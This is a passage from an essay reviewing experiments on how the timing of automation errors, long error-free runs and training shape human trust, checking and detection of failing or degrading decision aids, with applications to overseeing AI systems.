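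The smaller drop after a late error fits the beta model. It is more surprising that the early drop persisted, since neither that model nor forgetting predicts this. Confirmation bias might explain it, if people who lost faith in the algorithm early gave too little weight to its later successes.

In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) asked 208 people to assess each of 14 legal cases before and after receiving an AI system's advice. They measured reliance by how much the advice changed each judgement, and they also asked people to rate their trust. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors but recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

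A significant drop in only one group does not prove that the drops differ in size, since the other may have narrowly missed significance. Still, the result agrees with *When Algorithms Err* that early errors discourage people from following advice more than late errors do. Kahr and colleagues think that people build up trust while a system performs well and so become more tolerant of an occasional error. They disagree with *When Algorithms Err* about whether the effect of an early error lasts. According to a University of Zurich summary of Kahr's dissertation, early experiences "may anchor behavior", and growing familiarity may help people recover from errors but also lead them to comply with AI uncritically.

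Mesters (2025), in *When the AI is wrong*, found no support for the study's predictions that early errors would do more damage than late ones to trust and to advice-taking. In a simulated chemical plant, 197 participants estimated what percentage of an image's pixels were orange, with orange representing a reactive substance in a container. They then saw an AI assistant's estimate and gave a final answer. The assistant was wrong in 10% of trials, either early or late in the session.

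Mesters measured advice-taking with an index called weight on advice, which is usually

(final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate).

If a person first guesses 40%, the AI suggests 60% and the person settles on 50%, the index is 0.5, because the person moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's suggestion. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The groups did not differ significantly on this index, but they did differ in trust. People who had seen the error early gave higher trust ratings, the opposite of what was predicted.

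*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examines how much one obvious AI error changes a person's next decision. It uses about 60,000 judgements in which people stated a probability before and after seeing an AI recommendation. Participants' thoughts could not be observed directly, so the study looked for cases in which the AI had probably seemed obviously wrong. In these 3,122 cases, the person was at least 90% sure of an answer, the AI contradicted it, and the person barely changed their estimate.

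In the raw data, people shifted less towards the AI's recommendation on the next task after such an event. But people who tend to ignore advice are also more likely to experience such events. After the researchers controlled for differences between people, rounds and combinations of recommendation and initial belief, the shift was smaller by only 0.7 percentage points (p = 0.021). Two other measures of updating showed no significant change. A weakness of the method is that it selects people who had already rejected the recommendation, and an error that leads someone to abandon a correct answer may have a larger effect.

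Herold and colleagues showed participants records of past outcomes instead of having them work with the system. Each participant saw 24 records of eight outcomes, all successes or failures supposedly produced by AI stock forecasts, human forecasts or rolls of a die. After each record, participants bet on whether the next outcome would be a success. Each record had a counterpart with the same outcomes in reverse order, so the researchers could separate the effect of the number of successes from the effect of their timing. The analysis included 810 of the 900 participants.

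For the AI records, participants were 56 percentage points more likely to bet on success when most past outcomes were successes. Reversing the order of the outcomes had almost no effect on average, though in a more detailed statistical model, participants were slightly less likely to bet on the AI when its successes were recent, the opposite of a recency effect. People who can see a system's whole record at once seem to mostly count its successes. If so, the larger order effects in other experiments may depend on memory, the experience of being let down, or when the researcher asks for a judgment.

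### Why the results conflict

*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) lists the timing of trust measurement among the uncontrolled differences that might explain conflicting results about how systems can regain trust after an error. The same problem affects studies of when errors occur. Suppose that a person's trust is normally 8 out of 10, falls to 4 after any error and recovers by one point with each correct output. This person reacts identically to every error. Yet a researcher who observes a session of 20 outputs could reach three different conclusions about timing:

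| Measure of trust | Error on output 1 | Error on output 20 | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall after the error | 4 points | 4 points | Timing makes no difference |
| Average over the session | 7.5 | 7.8 | Early errors are worse |
| Rating at the end | 8 | 4 | Late errors are worse |

This explains much of the conflict. Freel and colleagues asked for a rating after the last image, when people in the late-error group had just seen the mistake and those in the early-error group had seen 13 correct labels since theirs. Mesters may have found lower trust after late errors for the same reason, if participants filled in the trust questionnaire at the end. Kahr and colleagues found that trust fell after both early and late errors and then recovered, much as in the example. A low rating straight after a late error may therefore be a poor predictor of how the person will treat the system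 an hour later.

The time left for recovery also affects measures of behaviour. If reliance drops for five decisions after any error, an error on the third of 20 outputs reduces it for all five, while an error on the nineteenth reduces it for only one before the session ends. An average over the session would make the early error look more harmful. To find out whether a late error's effect is temporary, researchers have to keep measuring reliance for long enough afterwards.

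Measurement does not fully explain the difference between early and late errors, however. *When Algorithms Err* separates how far reliance fell from how long it stayed low, and both were worse after early errors. Nourani and colleagues found that people who had just seen a long series of errors still gave higher estimates of the system's accuracy than people who had seen the errors first. If this result came from asking for ratings too soon after the late errors, the first group would have given the lower estimates.

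Severity seems to make timing effects larger but does not explain why late errors do more harm in some studies and early errors in others. Severe late errors did the most damage in Freel's experiment, but in *When Algorithms Err* a severe early error did more harm than a late one. The robot studies that Freel and colleagues review also have mixed results. In one, a robot's failure at the end of a task reduced trust more than an earlier failure, while in another, by Rossi and co-workers, severe errors had more effect at the beginning.

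An error might also matter more if it is surprising. A mistake on an easy task could well alarm people more, since it suggests that they have misunderstood what the system can do. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), a study of 577 people, reports that people used an AI tool less when it made more errors, but that errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Earlier studies that it cites found that people give lower estimates of a system's accuracy after it fails at something easy. Here too, an error may change people's beliefs about a system more than their behavior.

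The timing of an error cannot matter to people who do not notice it. This is the most likely reason that order made no difference to Nourani's novices. Mesters suggests it may also explain why timing had no effect on advice-taking, and participants could plausibly have overlooked a wrong estimate of how many pixels were orange. But timing did affect trust, which it should not have done if hardly anyone had noticed the errors. Some participants probably noticed them, lowered their opinion of the assistant and went on using its advice about as much as before.

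User control may also explain Mesters's result. Participants could move their answer any distance towards the AI's estimate, so they did not have to accept or reject it outright. *When Algorithms Err* found no significant effect of timing when people had more control. A person who can use part of a prediction has less reason to abandon the algorithm after a bad start, and so will continue to see how well it performs. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. However, Kahr's participants also made their own judgements before and after seeing the advice, and their reliance still fell after early errors. Control may therefore reduce the effect of timing without always removing it.

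A developer who can only approve or refuse an AI system's command has less control than an editor who can keep half of its draft. The experiments suggest that an early error is more likely to have a lasting effect on the developer, although nobody in these studies reviewed commands or drafts.

### Why lower reliance is not better detection

A drop in trust or reliance does not by itself show a gain in vigilance, because a person who follows a system less may reject more of its correct outputs without getting any better at finding its errors.

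Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Before a visible failure, a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 80% of the wrong ones. Afterward, the reviewer accepts 70% of the correct outputs and 60% of the wrong ones. The reviewer now catches ten more errors but also rejects 190 more correct outputs. In signal detection terms, the reviewer has adopted a looser criterion for reporting errors but is no better at distinguishing correct outputs from wrong ones. The change could still be worthwhile if missed errors do serious harm and rejecting correct outputs does little. A researcher who measured only overall acceptance would see it fall by 20 percentage points but could not tell whether the reviewer had found most of the errors or almost none.

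People often reject correct advice even when the AI has not recently made an error. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice and then saw an AI suggestion. When the suggestion differed from their choice, they switched to it 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They could therefore tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent, but they rejected more than half of the good ones. If an early error had lowered both rates equally, participants would have relied on the AI less without getting better at telling the suggestions apart.

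Lower trust after an AI error is not always a helpful correction, and it can accompany worse performance. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people made predictions with an AI system's help and then learned the true outcome. When they trusted the AI and it did worse than they would have done alone, their trust fell and their error increased on the next prediction. The system was better than people on average, so people who relied on it less lost some of its help. This analysis was exploratory, and the AI's failure may not have caused the worse performance.

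Deliberately showing people a system's faults can also reduce their reliance on it. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested whether a debugging exercise would help 234 people reject an AI system's bad advice and keep following its good advice. Participants relied on the system less after the exercise, and the researchers suggest that seeing its weaknesses early may have been the reason.

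Trust ratings and overall advice-taking also do not show whether a reviewer rejected an output because they found a mistake in it or because an earlier failure annoyed them. To tell these apart, an experiment has to record reviewers' checking directly and count the errors they catch separately from the correct outputs they reject.

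## Experiments on how carefully people check

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment that recorded both what people inspected and which errors they caught. In it, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, which ran by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor failed. A red alarm then came on and an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. If the student confirmed the diagnosis, the aid carried out the repair. If the repair was wrong, the alarm stayed red, so the error became visible.

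Students could check a diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the system's recent behaviour. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it and then appeared for 10 seconds, so the computer logged every reading a student opened. The researchers worked out which readings, usually two to four, a person needs to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. They measured checking as the share of these that the student opened before deciding. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute, so checking competed with other work.

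*Misuse of automation*, an earlier paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the same experiment, describes how the students prepared. They practised for about four hours and had to pass a test of diagnosing faults without help. They then tried out the aid, which was always right during practice. The researchers warned them that it was reliable but not perfect, and told them to cross-check every diagnosis.

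There were four groups of 22 students. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones over half an hour in two groups, and after 20 correct ones over two hours in the other two. One group in each pair had also seen the aid get the first fault wrong. All the students expected a session of five half-hour blocks, so they could not guess which fault would be the last.

### One early failure

Most students caught the final error, including 35 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. The table gives the number in each group who accepted the wrong diagnosis.

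| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| Early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

Overall, 20% of students who had not seen an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had. Manzey and colleagues report that this difference is significant (p < 0.03). An exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.05. That would have risen to about 0.12 if one more student in the early-failure groups had accepted the diagnosis. The data are compatible with an early failure reducing acceptance by anywhere from about 2 to 30 percentage points.

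Nearly all of the difference comes from the students who had seen only five correct diagnoses. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students without an early failure and two with one accepted the error, which is no evidence of a difference. The groups are too small to show whether the benefit lasted or wore off.

The evidence that checking stayed high is better. Across the two-hour session, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the needed readings, while those who had not seen one opened 92.0%. This difference was significant but small, and it did not shrink detectably from one half-hour block to the next. Over 20 diagnoses that each required three readings, an average student in the first group would have skipped about two of the 60 readings, and one in the second group about five. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to accept a diagnosis.

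The early failure sharply lowered students' trust ratings for the aid. The ratings took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to their starting level, and they never reached those of the group with no early failure. From the ratings alone, the effect of the early failure would have seemed to be wearing off, but the log still showed more thorough checking.

People went on checking a system they had largely come to trust again, and Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure has a more lasting effect on behaviour than on trust. The threshold rule for checking offers a simple explanation. Opening a few readings takes seconds, while a wrong repair leaves the student controlling the system by hand for at least another minute. Trust can therefore rise a good deal before the estimated error rate is too low to justify a check. Habit is another possible explanation, since a student who learns a full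 checking routine at the first fault may keep using it. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and they have different implications for a reviewer whose checks take ten minutes each.

The result is weaker evidence of a primacy effect than it may appear, because the experiment compares an early error with no error. At the final test, students in the early-failure groups had seen one error and the others had seen none. A failure at the tenth or fifteenth diagnosis might have had as large an effect. Even the equal-weight beta model, in which order makes no difference, predicts some lasting effect. With the starting values and weights used earlier, it predicts that trust after 20 correct diagnoses is 0.85 with the early failure and 0.96 without it. It also predicts a gap more than twice as large after five correct diagnoses, but the gap in checking did not follow that pattern.

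The researchers did not observe how students checked after a late error, because the session ended as soon as the student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The experiment shows that one visible failure can be followed by slightly more thorough checking for two hours. It is unknown whether a failure at the end of those two hours would have had a larger or smaller effect on the next day's work. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months or years in real workplaces, and that a laboratory has to compress them into a few hours.

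### Looking without seeing

A person can open the right readings and still fail to take them in. In Manzey's first experiment, 56 other students supervised the same life-support system. Forty-two had one of three versions of the aid, which differed in how much of the repair they planned and carried out, and 14 had no aid. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between versions. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

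Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, only 7 had skipped a needed reading; the other 11 had opened everything they needed to see that the aid was wrong. When the researchers took the aid away for a final block, students diagnosed faults about as accurately as they had before using it, and faster, so they had not lost the skill to recognise the problem.

Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed something odd and looked again. Those who accepted it spent no longer than usual, which suggests that they did not notice the contradiction. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at.

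In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the final decision and asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings had shown. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error had similar trouble remembering.

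These memory reports are suggestive, but they come from very few people. The nitrogen flow was much too low, yet three of the four students said it had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. They may have barely registered the number, or they may have seen it and later misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. The timing data from the first experiment do not depend on memory, so they are better evidence that attention failed during the check.

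Manzey and colleagues cite a similar failure outside this simulation, in which pilots in a flight simulator looked at the display showing their flight management system's mode but still made errors about the mode. Merritt and colleagues report two failed attempts to prevent complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid looking at it.

A reviewer can open every relevant file and still miss an error, so a log of opened files does not prove careful review, although many organisations would treat it as proof. In the first experiment, 11 students opened every reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. In the earlier invoice example, Reviewer B opened all 200 invoices and caught all four errors, but a third reviewer could open all 200 and catch none, and their logs would look the same.

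Recording how long reviewers spend on each item would be of limited use for judging how carefully they check. While the aid was right, the students who would later miss its error spent as much time on each reading as those who would catch it. The two groups' times differed only on the wrong diagnosis, and a manager who already knew which outputs were wrong would not need timing data to find them. Very short times could still reveal a reviewer who clicks through without reading. To find out whether other reviewers are paying attention, an organisation needs outputs with errors it already knows about, which is one reason to plant errors in live work.

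Click counts can also make people look less careful than they are. During the first experiment, students gradually opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but they kept opening about 93.5% of the essential ones. A supervisor who counted all clicks would have seen declining effort, though the students had mostly learned which readings they could safely ignore. A fair measure therefore has to start from what a reviewer needs to see to judge a particular output.

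Students checked even the essential evidence less thoroughly when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the steps for the simplest diagnoses and 91.1% for the hardest, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened. In these hard cases, students with the most automated aid completed significantly fewer steps than the others. Most of them opened the readings but skipped the interventions. Similarly, a software reviewer might read every changed line but not run the program, and a log of opened files would not show that.

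### Failures during training

If one early failure makes people check more, a trainer could stage one before the real work starts. Manzey's group had already tried this in 2008 with 24 people and a similar process-control simulation. Some participants experienced rare failures of the aid during training, while others were only told that it might fail. The first group checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. About a fifth of all participants later accepted a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not checked it properly.

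In the 2012 experiment, everyone was warned, but 9 of the 44 students who had only the warning still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Experiencing a failure may work better than a warning because it is more memorable, shows what an error looks like in the readings, and gives people practice at finding one. None of these experiments tested which reason matters most. The last two benefits would require a realistic failure, not just a dramatic story about someone else's mistake.

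After such failures, people seem to become more careful mainly about the kind of failure they experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some of their 24 participants with an aid that sometimes failed to raise an alarm, and only told others that failures might occur. Participants who had experienced missed alarms became less complacent about the alarm and later made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and were no less likely to accept a wrong one. Manzey and colleagues report that 75% of participants in this study accepted a wrong diagnosis.

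A later experiment with 45 people tested the same distinction over a longer period. Participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated plant with an automatic repair system. For one group the system always worked, for a second it sometimes misdiagnosed faults, and for a third it sometimes failed to detect them. A week later, everyone worked for three hours with a system that made both kinds of error. People who had trained with undetected faults were very likely to follow the system's wrong diagnoses. Participants made many more errors when the system misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one.

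Both experiments suggest that people remember an early failure roughly as a sign that one part of the system can break, and do not become more careful about everything the system does. A trainee on the invoice task who sees the AI system skip a page will probably learn to count the pages, but may still not compare the payment amounts with the originals. Training with only obvious failures could even do harm if people come to expect every failure to be obvious.

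In the 45-person experiment, the groups had different levels of trust after training, but these differences disappeared during the test session. A trust questionnaire at the end of that session would not have shown any effect of training, even though people's experiences in training still seemed to affect the errors they made.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Manzey and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, is more pessimistic. It concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that experts are susceptible to both. The training experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some participants in every study still accepted wrong diagnoses. Training with realistic failures appears to reduce the problem for the kind of failure it includes. Counting on more than that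 would be unwise, especially since two of these studies had only 24 participants each.

### Long periods of watching

Manzey's students checked when a red alarm came on. In another group of experiments, people had to watch for failures without an alarm, which is closer to Mackworth's clock test. These experiments are much stronger evidence that vigilance falls during a long reliable run.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. Participants handled tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the automation caught stayed high or stayed low, while for others it alternated between low and high every 10 minutes.

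After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. The pattern of reliability made no difference when monitoring was the only task.

The rarity of failures cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the constant systems failed relatively often. Changes in reliability seem to have kept people alert. People may have seen new errors in each unreliable period just as they were forgetting the earlier ones. Or they may have learned that the system was unpredictable and decided never to rely on it. Detection should fall towards the end of each reliable period if the first explanation is right, and stay level if the second is. The overall comparison between constant and varying automation does not show which is right.

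Frequent failures do not restore full vigilance either. Merritt and colleagues describe another experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even with very unreliable automation they did worse than people who monitored by hand. People apparently watch less simply because a machine is supposed to be watching too.

These systems all failed repeatedly, but the failures that most worry designers of highly reliable systems may happen only once in a person's experience. Some researchers have therefore tested whether people notice a single failure. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman placed one failure either early or late in a monitoring session, and people were less likely to detect the late one.

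Bailey and Scerbo (2007) extended this approach over several sessions. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures, and the researchers also tested whether they could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, a dissertation on what appear to be the same studies, Bailey (2004) reports that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. People who monitored highly reliable systems also kept getting worse with experience, particularly when the display was mentally demanding.

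Bailey found that participants who trusted the automation more also monitored it less well. Manzey found that students' checking stayed high even as their trust recovered. Both can be true because Bailey compared different people, and those who are generally confident in machines may watch them less in any circumstances, whereas Manzey followed the same students over time. A trust rating may therefore help identify which overseers are likely to be complacent but still be a poor way to track one overseer from week to week.

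### Why the length of the run mattered in some experiments

In Manzey's second experiment, 6 of 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 5 of 44 did so after 20. Among those who had seen no early failure, the number fell from six to three. These results appear to conflict with experiments in which vigilance declined during a reliable run.

The most likely reason is the alarm. An overseer can fail by not looking at all, or by looking but not examining the evidence properly. In the flight simulations, people had to keep deciding to turn from flying to the automation's display, and each uneventful look gave them less reason to look again. Manzey's students didn't have to decide when to look, because the alarm interrupted them and required a response. Checking the diagnosis then took only a few more clicks. There were therefore fewer points at which a long quiet period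 could affect what they did.

The competing tasks also differed in how much attention they needed. Flying an aircraft by hand needs almost continuous attention, so every glance elsewhere interrupts it. Recording a carbon dioxide level once a minute leaves most of the minute free. This fits the finding by Parasuraman and colleagues that the pattern of reliability had no effect when people had nothing else to do.

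Students in Manzey's longer groups also took breaks of about three minutes between blocks, which may have restored some of their attention. By the end they had diagnosed four times as many faults, so they had more practice at recognising each fault. That practice could have hidden a decline in attention, although it did not in Bailey's studies.

Five correct diagnoses may also have been too many for the shorter condition. Under the beta model with the values used earlier, five successes raise trust from 0.67 to 0.88, and another 15 raise it only to 0.96. If checking follows a similar curve, most of the decline would happen before the shorter groups were tested, and comparing 5 with 20 would show little difference. The students had also watched the aid succeed throughout practice, so even the shorter groups had seen more than five successes by the time they were tested.

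Finally, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. With 44 students in each group and only one critical decision per student, the data are compatible with anything from a 16-point decrease to a 12-point increase in the percentage of students who accepted the error after the longer run. An increase of 12 points would roughly double the number of missed errors. The checking data are more informative because they cover every diagnosis, and they showed no significant decline over two hours. But they would not reveal which students looked at the information without taking it in.

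In monitoring experiments with only one failure per session, a late failure follows both a longer error-free run and more time on the task, so fatigue or boredom could also explain why people miss it. Manzey's two groups with longer sessions help separate these explanations because they worked for about the same time, but only one saw an extra failure. After that failure, participants checked more but did not clearly accept fewer errors.

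In Parasuraman's experiment, people worked for the same length of time whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. If fatigue alone had reduced detection, both groups should have declined equally. They did not, so the pattern of failures must have affected vigilance.

The results that apply to a human overseer of AI depend on how the overseer receives the work. A person who must approve or reject each output is more like Manzey's students, and an early error might keep them checking for some time if the checks are quick. A person who is supposed to monitor an AI system while doing another job is more like the participants in the flight simulations. An error on the first morning is unlikely to keep that person checking, because the main risk is that they will have stopped looking by the afternoon.

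## Noticing that a reliable system has become worse

An AI system can start making more errors without warning, perhaps because its developer has updated the model or because the work has changed. Noticing this is harder for the overseer than spotting one wrong output. Manzey's students could have caught the wrong diagnosis by reading the right gauges, but an overseer can't detect a rise in the error rate from a single output. A wrong payment amount on Friday may be one of the system's usual occasional errors or the start of a decline, and the overseer can only tell by comparing the current error rate with the earlier one.

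### How many outputs it takes

Suppose a system's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. A reviewer knows the old rate, checks every output and catches every error. In 100 outputs, the reviewer should expect one error at the old rate and two at the new one. Two errors are no reason for alarm, because at the old rate there is a 26% chance of seeing two or more. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5%, the reviewer should raise the alarm only after four or more errors, and at the new rate there is only a 14% chance of seeing four or more.

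| Outputs checked | Expected errors at 1% | Expected errors at 2% | Errors needed to raise the alarm | Chance of detecting the decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14% |
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 84% |

The reviewer therefore needs to check about 1,000 outputs to have a good chance of noticing that the system's error rate has doubled. At two minutes each, that takes 33 hours. A developer who sees 300 prompts a week would have to check every one perfectly for more than three weeks, and a reviewer who opens one invoice in ten would reach 1,000 checks only after 10,000 invoices. A reviewer who also has to estimate the old error rate from experience needs to check about 1,800 outputs before the change and 1,800 after it for an 80% chance of detecting it. Even an attentive overseer may take a month to notice such a decline.

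A change in error rate is much easier to detect when the rates are higher. A reviewer who raises the alarm at 16 errors in 100 outputs has an 87% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, and a 4% chance of a false alarm if the rate stays at 10%. Most laboratory aids are about this unreliable, so researchers can study declines within an hour. But they can infer little from these experiments about how quickly people would notice a decline in a system that is right 99% of the time.

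Organisations can partly solve this problem by adding up the errors their reviewers find. If ten reviewers each check 100 outputs and the system's error rate doubles, each might find about two errors instead of one, which is too small a difference for any of them to conclude that the system has become worse. Together they would find about 20 instead of ten, which is stronger evidence of a change.

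### The detection threshold

In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated how large a decline in reliability must be before people report it. They reanalysed their own experiment, in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of 12 scenarios, participants first saw at least 60 outputs to learn the aid's normal reliability, either 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 outputs, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants verified each output and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had become permanently worse.

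In the original analysis, people reported larger declines in reliability earlier and more accurately. When the aid started at 90% reliability, they took longer to report a decline than when it started at 75%, but their reports were more accurate. The aid's errors were false alarms in half the scenarios and missed scratches in the other half, and the reanalysis combines the two.

The reanalysis describes the chance that a participant has pressed the button by a given point. Its model is

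log odds of a report = *a* + *b* × loss,

where the loss is in percentage points, *a* reflects how readily people report a decline when there is none, and *b* is how much each lost point adds. The detection threshold is the loss at which half of people have reported a decline, or −*a*/*b*. By output 100, *a* was −0.788 and *b* was 0.312 after a 75% start, which gives a threshold of 2.5 points. After a 90% start, *a* was −2.359 and *b* was 0.514, and the threshold was 4.6 points. Both thresholds are interpolations, since no scenario had a loss between 0 and 5 points.

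The threshold fell as people watched for longer. After a 75% start, it was 6.4 points at output 60 and 4.1 at output 80. Each new output gave people another chance to press the button, and only the first press counted, so the lower threshold does not mean that they became much better at recognising a decline. Even with no loss, a typical participant's chance of having reported a decline rose from 2% at output 20 to 31% at output 100. The effect of each lost point also grew slightly, but not significantly.

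### Does a good record make people discount errors?

Tan and colleagues suggest that high early reliability leads people to expect good performance and to need more evidence before they report a decline, which makes them more likely to dismiss the first errors as chance. If so, a long run of correct outputs from an AI system would make its overseers slower to notice when it got worse.

The false reports give this explanation some support. When reliability had not changed, a typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a decline by output 100 after a 75% start, but only a 9% chance after a 90% start. The threshold was therefore lower after the 75% start partly because people were more ready to report a decline. If they had been equally ready to make false reports after the 90% start, the threshold after that start would have been only 1.5 points, lower than after the 75% start.

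People distinguished real losses of accuracy from no loss more sharply when the system started at 90% accuracy than when it started at 75%. Each percentage point lost multiplied the odds that people reported a loss by 1.67 after the 90% start, compared with 1.37 after the 75% start. This is probably because the same loss is easier to see when errors are rare. A 5-point loss raises the expected number of errors in 100 outputs from 10 to 15 after a 90% start, an increase of half, and from 25 to 30 after a 75% start, an increase of a fifth.

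People might also make fewer false reports after a good start because they see fewer errors. For example, someone might count errors in blocks of 20 outputs and report a decline whenever a block has at least three more than usual, which means at least eight errors with the 75% aid or five with the 90% aid. This person applies the same standard to both aids and doesn't place extra trust in the better one. If errors occur at random, this rule gives the following chances of a report by output 100, shown beside those for a typical participant.

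| Loss of reliability | Participant, 75% start | Rule, 75% start | Participant, 90% start | Rule, 90% start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 42% | 9% | 20% |
| 5 points | 68% | 73% | 55% | 61% |
| 10 points | 91% | 92% | 94% | 90% |

The rule reproduces most of the pattern without any discounting. Random clusters of errors are more common with the 75% aid, so they cause more false reports. The match is still far from perfect. Participants hardly ever reported a decline in the first 20 outputs, while the rule would do so more often. Participants also made less than a third as many false reports after the 90% start as after the 75% start, while the rule makes about half as many. A good record may therefore make people somewhat more reluctant to report a decline, but the experiment is weak evidence for this.

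Differences between people were at least as important. When the system started at 75% reliability and did not get worse, someone one standard deviation more ready to report than the typical participant had about a 75% chance of falsely reporting a decline, while someone one standard deviation less ready had about a 6% chance. An organisation that relies on a single overseer to notice a decline will get very different results depending on who that is.

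The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the aid's past record from the effect of its current error rate, because the aid was never less than 80% reliable after a 90% start and never more than 75% reliable after a 75% start. To isolate the effect of the past record, researchers have to give people aids that differ in reliability at first and are equally reliable later.

### Beliefs that lag behind the system

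Jack Hutchinson and his colleagues ran such an experiment with the ship-classification task that Strickland and colleagues later used to compare learning models. For the first 40 ships, the automated adviser was right 90% of the time for one group of students and 60% for another. For the next 80, it was right 75% of the time for both groups. Across this and two similar experiments, students' estimates moved towards the adviser's true reliability but never fully caught up. Overseers are therefore likely to overrate a system for a while after it declines from 90% to 75%, and to underrate one that has improved from 60% to 75%.

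The learning rates that Strickland and colleagues fitted give an idea of how long the lag may last. The slow rates averaged between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the group, so after 40 outputs at a new level of reliability, a person's slow estimate would have moved between a third and four fifths of the way to that level. A small decline may never trigger the switch to the fast estimate.

In another of Hutchinson's experiments, the adviser's reliability fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and then returned to 90%. Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning fit best for 47% of those who experienced the smallest drop, 26% for the medium drop and 4% for the largest. Even the smallest drop tripled the number of errors, from 4 to 12 in 40 ships, and the students found out after each ship whether the adviser had been right. Some of them may not have been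 trying to keep track.

People may be slower to accept that a system has improved than that it has declined. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) report in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* that a period of low reliability lowered students' later estimates of an adviser's reliability, even after the adviser became highly reliable again. This is some evidence that early errors have a lasting effect, although the study concerns a long period of low reliability rather than a single failure. After that period, students' estimates were also a worse guide to how often they accepted the advice.

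People's estimates of a system's reliability can be wrong in two ways. They may fail to change when the system does, or they may change in the right direction but still be far from the true figure. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) treats the first as a question of sensitivity and the second as one of calibration, and examines how both depend on people's exposure to a system and how noticeable its errors are. On average, Hutchinson's students were sensitive but poorly calibrated.

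Trust ratings can stay the same when an aid's reliability changes. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 people to judge whether images contained more blue or more orange. An aid then gave its answer, and participants could change theirs. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Trust ratings did not change detectably in either group. But when the aid disagreed with them, people tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it declined.

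People can rely less on an aid that has become worse without noticing the change, even unconsciously. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone and, however reliable the aid is, switches to 48% of its correct suggestions and 34% of its wrong ones when they disagree, the switching rates found in the experiment on AI explanations described earlier. When the aid is always right, the person switches in 48% of disagreements. When it is right half the time, the person was right in more of the disagreements, and the rate falls to 38%. Reliance falls with the aid's reliability even though the person's opinion of the aid and way of responding to it have not changed.

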